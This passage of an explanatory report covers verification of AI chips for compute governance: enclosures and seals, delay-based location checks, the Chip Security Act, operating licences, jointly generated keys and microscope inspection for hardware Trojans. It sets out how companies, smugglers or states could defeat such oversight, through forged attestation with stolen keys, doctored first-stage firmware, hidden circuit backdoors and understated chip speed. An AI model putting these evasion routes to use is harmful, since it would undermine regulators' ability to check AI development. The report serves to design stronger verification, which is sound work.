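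The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues for doing all of the development in the open, because people come to trust a design they have been able to test. The drawback for producers is having to disclose some of their engineering. A small separate module would limit the disclosure, since the producer could publish the module and keep the rest of the accelerator secret.

### Seals and enclosures

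None of these fixes stops someone from opening a server and tampering with its circuits. To guard against that, the equipment needs tamper evidence, which lets an inspector find traces of interference, or a tamper-responsive enclosure, which wipes the keys or destroys the chip if someone breaks in.

The simplest tamper evidence comes from seals, locks and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Seals can be defeated, as researchers have reportedly done with some from the Cold War. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think it would be hard to defeat them across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing.

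A more elaborate enclosure has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. In one design, called a physically unclonable function, the device derives its secret key from those properties, which differ slightly between enclosures because of random manufacturing variation. If someone breaks the mesh, the device can no longer reproduce its key or sign reports. The design needs no battery. But deriving the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop an attack in progress, and the key still has to pass through the chip's circuits whenever the device uses it.

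A tamper-responsive enclosure checks the mesh continuously, along with sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage. It needs a battery so that the company can't blind the sensors by cutting the power. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the accelerator:

- Capacitors send a destructive voltage through it. This could work on existing chips.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently, spoil its circuits. The producer would have to design them into the chip.
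- A small charge of a material that burns very hot destroys part of it. This is still experimental.

Heat makes the enclosure harder to secure. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Air could flow through a metal foam with no straight path to the inside, or a sealed loop of liquid could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

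Sealed enclosures would also have to be opened for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected stops. If each GPU had a 1 per cent chance of needing replacement in a given year, a sealed server with eight GPUs would have about an 8 per cent chance of needing to be opened, and a sealed rack with 72 would have about a 51 per cent chance. Large enclosures are easier to build around existing equipment, but every repair gives the company an excuse to open one. The owner could include spare GPUs in each enclosure and leave it closed until several had failed.

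The boundary of the enclosure also determines what has to be encrypted. If it surrounds a single chip, an attacker can reach the cables outside. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. For the 900 billion bytes a second that an H100 can exchange over NVLink, the share of its computing power would be

$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

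The same calculation gives about 0.5 per cent for PCIe traffic and 11 per cent for traffic to the GPU's main memory. Dedicated circuits could do this work, so these figures roughly indicate the extra hardware and power needed, not measured slowdowns.

Secure enclosures already exist for small cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They found it hard to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each additional device, which is the figure a regulator most needs.

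### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari compares chip security to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to make sure that cheating leaves evidence, but doesn't make it physically impossible. On this view, chip security has to make an attack more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and has to leave traces that inspectors can find when a state attacks its own chips.

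The calculation supports this for large violations, as it did for Shavit's snapshots. If the company has tampered with 400 of its 10,000 GPUs, 57 random inspections are again enough for a 90 per cent chance of picking a tampered one. Less reliable seals can also work, but they require more inspections. If an inspector recognises tampering only half the time, 114 inspections give the same chance of detection, and if only one time in ten, about 575 are needed.

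Small violations are harder to detect. If the company has tampered with only four GPUs, the regulator has to inspect nearly 4,400 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a tampered one, even with perfect seals. Although four GPUs are too few to train a large model, one may be enough to steal secrets. So tamper evidence protects the regulator's count of chip-hours much better than it protects the model weights or secret test questions inside an enclosure.

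The other objection is that an inspector may discover a broken seal only after the forbidden training has finished. Seals also won't deter a state that has already decided to leave a treaty. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have done, but where an owner has promised what the chips will or won't do in future, they want enclosures that disable the accelerator when someone tampers with them. O'Gara and colleagues likewise call for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

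For the regulator in the example, tamper evidence is the better place to start. The regulator wants to check a claim about the past three months and can punish the company afterwards, and seals don't require a self-destruct mechanism in every server. But traces of tampering are useless if the company can refuse inspections or report suspicious GPUs as lost, so the rules would have to treat a missing chip as seriously as a broken seal.

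### Software, firmware, boards and chips

Some repairs require much more work from the chipmaker than others. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work needed to build a complete monitoring system, mostly in person-years. The table matches their estimates to the repairs above, ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Change | What it could repair | Work and cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the CPUs | Better logs and automatic checks of declared jobs | About 28 person-years for a basic version | Shortest; two companies were building early versions in 2025 |
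| Firmware | Permanent secure boot, rollback protection, reports tied to one server | 2–4 person-years to assess existing processors, plus the producer's own work | 2–4 years for full monitoring if integration is easy |
| New board or added parts | Enclosures, or a replacement network card with its own security processor | 10–40 person-years to design an open security processor, plus parts and installation | 2–4 years if the parts fit existing machines |
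| New chip | Dedicated security module, hardware counter, corrected read-only memory | Similar design work, plus integration into each producer's chip | 3.7–7.9 years |

At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the software would cost about $8 million, and designing the security processor would cost between $3 million and $12 million. These sums cover research and design but not production. IFP proposes a three-year programme of around $30 million to develop a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to the point where industry could take over. Actual funding has been smaller. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for this kind of hardware in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware mechanisms after an announcement in 2025.

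Software changes are the quickest to make because anyone can write them, but software is only as secure as the chips it runs on. Firmware usually needs its producer's signature, and one server contains firmware from several companies. A single change, such as removing the option to disable secure boot, should take much less time than building the full monitoring system in the table.

For added parts, the price per machine matters more than the design. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept a price increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. For the company's $300 million of GPUs, that means $3 million to $6 million, $15 million or $60 million. Nobody has yet shown that an enclosure for a 1,200-watt chip would keep the increase within these limits.

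Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development followed by four years for deployment, or 5.5 to eight years in total. The two estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent because Onni Aarne worked on both. If chipmakers began in late 2026, the new chips would become dominant in frontier development sometime between about 2030 and 2034.

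Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data-centre construction. New chips can't meet that date, so the remaining options are software, firmware and perhaps some added parts. Ansari sees another deadline, because governments can require changes to nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

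### The cost of replacing existing chips

If the chips already in use have a flaw that no update can fix, their owners might have to replace them early. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion.

That figure is now too low for the whole fleet. The 4 million covers only NVIDIA's shipments in 2023. Petrie and Aarne, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, report that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was growing about 2.3 times a year. If that rate has continued since the end of 2023, the total has grown by a factor of

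$$2.3^{2.75} \approx 10$$

Replacing ten times as much computing power at the H100's price would cost about $1.2 trillion. Newer chips do more work per dollar, and if they do three times as much, the cost falls to about $400 billion. The original $120 billion estimate is also rough, because many of the GPUs shipped in 2023 were slower than an H100 and chips from earlier years are left out. Several hundred billion dollars is more realistic, but it still excludes other producers' accelerators and the CPUs, which can have the same weaknesses.

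A regulator might not need to replace every existing chip. Rules on large-scale training could exempt small clusters, and added enclosures or outside monitoring might make some flawed chips usable. Owners also retire old chips over time. If the rules applied only to new purchases, the added security would raise the price by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, or $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion on $120 billion of chips. The regulator would then have to rely on other methods for the several years that old chips were still doing frontier work.

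## Location checks and operating licences: what governments ask of chipmakers

So far, governments have mainly asked chipmakers where their chips are, rather than what code they run. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting round the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

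*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the US think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A single inspection can't prevent this, so officials want a check they can repeat cheaply.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes separate checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Only the location check involves the chip itself. An exporter would check use by comparing the customer's stated purpose with company records and other public information.

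ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a November 2026 US Commerce Department rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the computing power that Chinese firms can rent. The rule goes beyond location, because inspectors enforcing the cap need to know how much computation a customer used. The GPU's signed report doesn't contain that number, so inspectors will presumably have to rely on the cloud companies' own records.

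### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method of locating a chip uses the same signed identity as attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the GPU a message, the GPU returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

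$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer because a smuggler might use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

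If the landmark is in Singapore and the GPU is supposed to be in Malaysia, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan, in southern China, which is a little under 2,000 km from Singapore. In 15 milliseconds, a signal could reach a GPU 1,500 km away and return through fibre, or 2,250 km away at the speed of light, so a 15-millisecond reply rules out Hainan only if the verifier is sure the signal went through fibre.

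The delay gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance. Cable detours, router queues and the time the GPU needs to sign all make the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can add to the delay but can't remove the travel time, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near. A slow reply can still come from a nearby chip. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the bound would be at least 3,000 km even for a GPU in the next room. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it knew that the chip couldn't sign any faster.

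Requiring the GPU to sign its reply stops an ordinary computer in Malaysia from simply replying in place of a GPU in China. The computer would have to forward the message to China and wait for the signed reply, which would lengthen the delay. This protection fails if the smuggler has extracted the GPU's key, because the computer in Malaysia can then sign the reply itself. A smuggler has the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires, but would have to extract a separate key for each GPU.

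Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because GPS signals are too weak to get into data centres and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. The delay method also protects privacy better, since it doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or anything about the work it is doing. However, Avellar notes that it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Someone therefore has to decide how long a chip can go without reporting before this is treated as a warning sign.

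The method looks cheap. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. It estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers instead, which could cost even less.

A 1,000-kilometre limit would show the regulator in the example roughly which part of the world the 10,000 GPUs are in. It would not show that they are in the declared building, and even if they were, they could be used to train a forbidden model.

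### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 TRT World reported that NVIDIA had built a location feature into a new service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a software agent that collects operating data (telemetry) from GPUs to monitor their health, integrity and inventory. An NVIDIA official said the location estimate relies on the communication delay to servers that NVIDIA runs and on the GPU's confidential computing functions, presumably so that the GPU can sign its replies. The company planned to offer the feature on Blackwell first and was looking into supporting the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

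The software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use it, so that Commerce Department auditors could check which chips these companies have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 3 per cent of the number NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone.

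NVIDIA has not disclosed any procedures or penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. This matters because the agent runs on the customer's own computers, where a dishonest customer can switch it off. Somebody then has to notice and investigate. NVIDIA also runs the servers that measure the delay, so auditors have to trust the company's measurements as well as its chips.

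### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress want to require some kind of check for all exported AI chips. They introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, one of its sponsors, Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

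Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. Any of these could qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company based in the US or another organisation the department considers reliable
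- a delay check with a landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the department finds convincing

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but no chip signs them. The Commerce Department could meet the whole requirement with inspectors and paperwork, in which case the law would add nothing to what chips can report.

The text also specifies that it doesn't direct the department to require kill switches (which would let someone shut a chip down remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need hardware changes. These clauses prevent anyone from reading the law as an order to introduce such features, but they don't ban them.

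The rules would also exempt CPUs and all chips inside the United States. Both exemptions make sense in a law meant to catch smugglers, but they make it less useful for checking AI development, because the evidence about AI software has to come from the CPU and many of the largest AI developers are in the United States.

Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, compares the committee's version with the original in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The committee's version extends the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year, and better mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which gives a dishonest company time to hide things before a scheduled visit. Under the committee's version, the final rule must require companies to tell the department when a mechanism fails to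 confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Huizenga's June text is weaker, saying only that the rule "may" require this. The department could also waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

The department may, but need not, keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Rehman would make this compulsory because the record could later help to verify a treaty. It could help the regulator in the example to find undeclared data centres, which attestation can't do. If 5,000 chips disappeared from the record, inspectors would at least know how many to look for.

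The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031. That would cover ten more staff to write rules, process licences and prepare reports, so exporters would have to do most of the checking.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the defence package with minimal changes. Congress still had to release the package and vote on it, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

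### Can chipmakers do it, and is it worth the cost?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats the phrase in arguing against the bill. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Infobae's account of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

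Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. But NVIDIA has since made its own location software compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible. The association has a stronger case for calling it "untested". NVIDIA's figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that the software runs on a large scale, but most customers who chose to install it had no reason to try to defeat it. A real test would involve skilled people with smuggled chips trying to fool the landmark servers.

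In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. The researchers assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay method met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

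They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method in any scenario, so the ranking didn't depend on which assumptions within the simulated range were right. Feldgoise nevertheless said that the delay method has serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement. Avellar would similarly use the delay method for screening and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

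Critics also worry about security and sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in the chips. The risk seems modest if the GPU only signs a message, which it can already do. But a central record of every chip's location would attract spies.

A former congressman made the argument about sales in Townhall. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Huawei's growth came while the US was restricting sales to China, so it is weak evidence about whether a buyer in, say, Malaysia would reject an NVIDIA chip because it supports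 location checks.

### Chips that need a licence to run

The Chip Security Act would help officials to find a smuggled chip but not to stop it from working. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was planning a bill that would both track chips and prevent them from starting up without a valid licence. According to Infobae, he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced processors.

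The technical name for this is offline licensing. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it works, and then slows down or turns off. It is "offline" because the chip doesn't need a live connection to the authority that issues the licence. A workable scheme could have these steps:

1. The authority signs a licence that names one chip, an amount of computation and a serial number.
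2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and refuses any serial number it has already used.
3. A secure meter on the chip subtracts the computation as the chip works.
4. At zero, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

CNAS notes that some chipmakers already offer similar operating licences, which let them deactivate certain chip features remotely. A chip could also enforce a narrower rule, such as a limit CNAS describes on how many chips may exchange data at high speed. This would stop an owner from connecting thousands of chips to train a frontier model while still allowing smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues propose using encrypted connections between chips for the same purpose.

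Operating licences would let officials stop a chip without finding it. A GPU smuggled into a secret data centre would stop working when its licence ran out. The licensing authority could also force owners to install security updates by refusing to renew licences for chips running old firmware.

How quickly this works depends on the size of each licence. Suppose the regulator gives each of the company's 10,000 GPUs a licence with enough for 30 days of use and discovers a violation on day 10. The remaining 20 days amount to 4.8 million chip-hours, or about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations at the speed assumed earlier, which is seven times the treaty threshold of $10^{24}$. With one-day licences, the company would have at most 240,000 chip-hours left, or about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. But the regulator would have to issue 10,000 licences every day, and a two-day fault on its side would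 stop every GPU.

Licences also give the owner a strong reason to attack the chip, because breaking the meter would allow unlimited use. CNAS says existing protections would need significant hardening first.

### Who could switch the chips off?

Whoever renews the licences can also shut down other people's computers by refusing to renew them. An attacker who disabled the licensing authority could stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and power companies. A government that controlled the authority could threaten to cut off another country during an unrelated dispute, or deny computing power to its opponents at home. Shorter licences make enforcement faster because unrenewed chips stop sooner, but this also makes all of these threats more immediate.

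Buyers are already suspicious of much milder features. In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator asked NVIDIA whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the US to get into secure systems. NVIDIA denied this, TRT World reports. According to Transformer, the company said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and argued that both were bad ideas for GPUs.

A delay check only requires the GPU to sign a message, and it can't stop the chip or read its data. China's concern does have a precedent, however. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that purportedly improved security but had a built-in backdoor to private data. China also can't confirm NVIDIA's denial, because the GPU's firmware is closed and NVIDIA could later sign a different version. This is one reason a state might want evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's producer.

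For licences, one possible safeguard is to require approval from several parties. Five states could each hold a signing key, for example, and the chip would accept a licence only with enough of their signatures. But a rule that makes it harder to shut chips down also makes it easier to keep them running. If $k$ of $n$ parties must approve a renewal, then $n-k+1$ refusals are enough to block it:

| Approvals needed, out of five | Refusals that stop the chips | Consequence |
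|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A violator needs only one friend to keep its chips running |
| 3 | 3 | Three allied states can keep chips running or shut them down |
| 5 | 1 | Any one state can shut down everyone's chips |

The middle row is a reasonable compromise if the five states are independent, because no single government could shut down a rival and a thief would need three keys to issue false licences. But if three of the states belong to one alliance, that alliance controls the chips. The votes also don't protect against a flaw in the chip's licensing circuits, or against a producer that can sign firmware that ignores the result.

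Another option is to let chips run by default and stop only when several parties sign a shutdown order. This would be much safer for honest owners, because a broken licensing authority couldn't stop their chips. But a smuggler would disconnect the chips so that the order never arrived. Licences work against hidden chips only because the chips stop when nobody renews them, so honest owners' chips would also stop if the authority failed to renew their licences.

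The regulator in the example doesn't need to take that risk, because the company is within its jurisdiction. It can inspect the building, fine the company or have the power cut off. The case for licences is strongest for exported chips that might end up with an owner no court can reach, but the foreign buyers of those chips also have the most reason to fear a remote shutdown.

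## Trusting a report without trusting the chip's producer

China cannot confirm NVIDIA's assurance that its chips contain no backdoors, and the United States could not confirm a similar assurance from Huawei. Attestation has the same problem, because every signed report depends on the producer's keys, reference values and circuits.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training and to check each other's clusters. The Chinese clusters use Huawei accelerators and the American ones use NVIDIA's, so each country has to check chips designed by a company in the other country.

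The United States would depend on Huawei in three ways. Huawei would have to build the reporting feature into the chip, because a chip can't sign a useful report without a secret key and a way to take measurements. It would have to vouch for the keys and the reference values. And it would have to design the chip honestly, so that the chip measures the code it actually loads.

If Huawei doesn't build the feature, the Americans will notice because no reports arrive, but they might never notice if Huawei vouches dishonestly. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report of any measurements without having the chip. Chinese officials with copies of the keys could write perfect reports on a laptop while the real chips trained a forbidden model. Huawei could also publish the hash of doctored firmware as the approved value, and chips running that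 firmware would pass. A dishonestly designed chip is even harder to detect, because it would sign the approved hash whatever it had loaded, even if its key were completely secure.

These dangers matter less for the regulator in the earlier example, because NVIDIA would gain little by forging reports for one customer. But under a treaty, a government could order everyone involved to help forge them. Baker and colleagues note that verification research has to consider hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all colluding against the verifier, whereas ordinary security products can usually rely on at least one of these groups.

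Using American chips everywhere wouldn't help. The United States would then trust the reports from Chinese clusters, but China would have to worry that the chips were leaking its secrets.

### How far to rely on producers

Rivalry between states is the main argument against depending on the chip's producer. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on hardware vendors based in one country. Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust helps, but it would not reassure China, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American.

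Producers also have commercial reasons to limit security improvements. The same chip has to run the AI software and report on it, so a security improvement may delay the whole product or make it slower. Private AI services create some demand for attestation, but Gloria Z argues that a company gains little from making it withstand a hostile state. She expects companies to neglect inconvenient procedures, such as revoking keys.

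A producer is also a single point of failure. A thief who steals its root key, or a government that forces the producer to hand it over, can certify any number of false keys, while an attacker who opens chips in a laboratory has to extract a key from each one.

The case for cooperating with producers is mostly practical. They already sell attestation, know their own designs and can sign new firmware for chips that customers already own. Gloria Z hopes that governments could add a checklist to this commercial infrastructure, which would be easier than persuading companies to adopt a separate system. Ansari cites a development time of 18 months to four years, but that assumes leading chip firms do the work, and an outsider would first have to find out how the chip works.

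Harack and colleagues argue that the most advanced chips are very difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively. They point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet technical teams jointly developed and tested methods for nuclear verification. Work on the equipment for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began years before the two sides signed it.

I think the two arguments are compatible, because a verifier can use what a producer builds without relying on the producer's claims about it. Only Huawei can add a reporting feature to Huawei's chips in the near future, but other parties could also certify the keys, calculate the reference values or check the circuits.

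### Keys that no single party controls

NVIDIA currently makes each GPU's private key, certifies the matching public key and signs the firmware. Baker and colleagues say that when the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer, both key generation and firmware signing need safeguards.

The two states could make the keys together. Inspectors from both would visit the factory, and each side would feed a secret random number into every chip. The chip would calculate its private key as

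$$k = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

where $a$ is the American number, $b$ is the Chinese number and $H$ is a hash function. The chip would release only the public key. Neither side could calculate $k$ without the other's number.

A rigged chip might use a key that Huawei had stored in advance instead of calculating one from both numbers. To catch this, the Americans could pick some finished chips at random. Both sides would reveal their numbers for those chips, recalculate the keys and check that the resulting public keys matched the chips' public keys. These chips' keys would no longer be secret, so the chips would be good candidates for the destructive inspection described below.

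Gloria Z suggests another approach, the physically unclonable function described earlier for secure enclosures. If the chip itself had one, nobody would choose the key, but someone would still have to record which public key belongs to which chip. With either method, a dishonest circuit could leak the key later, so the verifier still has to inspect the circuits.

Each state would then sign a certificate for every public key its inspectors had recorded, and the verifier would accept only keys with both signatures. Huawei could no longer certify a chip that didn't exist. There is precedent for certificates from outside the company, since NVIDIA already lets customers install their own certificate chains on some network cards.

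Certificates also have to be revocable. Baker and colleagues observe that revocation is a standard function of cryptographic systems and keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness. But if revocation required China's consent, China could protect a key it had stolen. The United States should therefore be able to reject a key without that consent. This power is less dangerous than the power to refuse an operating licence, because the chip keeps working and only its reports are no longer accepted. The United States could still abuse it by rejecting thousands of good keys and then accusing China of failing to report, so the treaty would need a quick procedure for inspecting the affected chips and issuing new keys.

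Replacing a key requires hardware support. If the original key is in fuses, the chip needs spare fuses or some other protected memory for the new one. Ansari describes a metering proposal that would store licence-checking public keys in memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture. This would prevent anyone from secretly replacing the keys, but also from revoking them.

The authority to sign firmware needs similar limits, because Huawei could undo all these precautions with one malicious update. The chip could refuse any update that Huawei and the United States had not both signed. But the United States might then delay fixing a flaw that its own hackers were using. China would be safer if the chip ran any firmware Huawei signed and recorded the version, and the United States accepted reports only from versions it had examined.

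### Reference values that both sides calculate

A reference value from Huawei is Huawei's claim about what the firmware's hash should be. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could instead create the values together by emulating an approved start-up. An emulator is a program that imitates a chip, so it can run the same start-up sequence and calculate the same hashes.

The procedure might go as follows:

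1. Huawei loads its firmware onto a trusted cluster that both sides have secured.
2. Both sides inspect the emulator and agree on the chip settings to use.
3. American test programs search the firmware for backdoors without letting American staff copy it.
4. The emulator runs the start-up and hashes each stage in turn, as the chip would.
5. The cluster releases only the final hashes, and both sides sign them.

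If a chip in a Chinese data centre later reports a different hash, it has loaded different code or used different settings. Settings such as a security fuse or a debugging option can change the measurements, so the two sides would have to run the emulator once for each approved combination.

Huawei's code never leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues add that the same method could produce reference values without exposing the prover's own code.

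The trusted cluster can't rely on the chips under dispute. If it used Huawei's confidential computing to hide the firmware from the Americans, the Americans would have to trust the same hardware they were trying to check. Baker and colleagues warn that such technologies are secure only on equipment that the verifier has other reasons to trust. The cluster could use slower, simpler computers, since emulating a chip's start-up takes far less computation than training a model.

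### When the firmware measures itself

Joint reference values expose a chip that runs the wrong code only if the chip reports that code accurately. Nothing measures the first stage of start-up, so if Huawei has tampered with it, the chip can load forbidden firmware and put the approved hash in the report. The signature will still be valid, and the hash will match the emulator's result.

Baker and colleagues compare this to a trick the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, in which a compiler hides its own malicious code. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because the chip can sign a false measurement as quickly as a true one. Attestation should still detect cruder tampering, such as replacing a later stage while leaving the first one alone.

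To rule out the more sophisticated trick, the verifier has to read the first-stage code without relying on the chip to report it. That code is often in read-only memory, so an inspector could open the chip and examine the memory under a microscope. Baker and colleagues would ideally limit this inspection to the first-stage code. Once the inspector knows that this code is trustworthy, the verifier can rely on it to measure the rest of the code, provided that the circuits execute it correctly.

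A chip's circuits may not be trustworthy. They could contain a hardware backdoor, also called a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change that can stay dormant until it receives a particular signal, such as a secret 128-bit number. An inspector who tried a billion numbers a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all, so ordinary testing won't find such a backdoor.

Designers can add circuits that look for Trojans, but a dishonest manufacturer can alter these too. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives the example of a detection circuit modified so that it never raises the alarm.

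A producer can also understate a chip's speed. If Huawei declares that an accelerator does $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and it actually does twice as many, a cluster could complete its declared work in half the time and use the other half for a secret job. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the new chip with known ones for an approximate figure. To get a precise one, inspectors could work out from the circuits how many operations the chip does in each clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

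### From the declared design to the silicon

Engineers usually write a chip's design in a hardware description language, which looks like program code. Software turns this into a netlist, which lists the chip's components and connections, and then into a layout, which gives the position and shape of every feature on every layer. A factory called a foundry makes the chip from the layout. NVIDIA designs its GPUs but relies on foundries to manufacture them.

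A backdoor could enter at any of these steps, so the verifier has to check them all:

1. The producer discloses the design, the netlist and the layout.
2. The verifier picks chips at random from those the prover has received.
3. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope.
4. Software compares the images with the declared layout.
5. Engineers reconstruct the netlist from the layout and compare it with the declared design.
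6. Experts search the design itself for flaws and backdoors.

Chip companies already use the first parts of this process to investigate faulty products and patent disputes. For the fifth step, the verifier could instead re-run the software that turned the design into a layout. But this software can give a different result each time, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that designing a single modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They list efficiently checking a scanned layout against the original design as an open research problem.

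The inspection destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that X-rays could in theory show the inside of an intact chip, but this has so far required a particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is gentler but can't resolve enough detail. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive method that could image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip.

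Much of the earlier research compares suspect chips with a "golden" chip that is known to be clean. The United States wouldn't have a golden Huawei chip, because Huawei might have put the backdoor in every one. It would have to compare the images with an agreed design instead.

### What the microscope can miss

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best public test of this method. One team of researchers made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another looked for the changes in microscope images. The chips' smallest features were nominally 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

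Electronics For You reports that the searchers found every change on the three chips with larger features. They examined more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers build chips from, and raised about 500 false alarms. They missed some changes on the 28-nanometre chip, where specks of dirt could obscure a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes, even at 28 nanometres. But on all four chips, they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the images and do different things, which a cleverer attacker could have exploited. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same.

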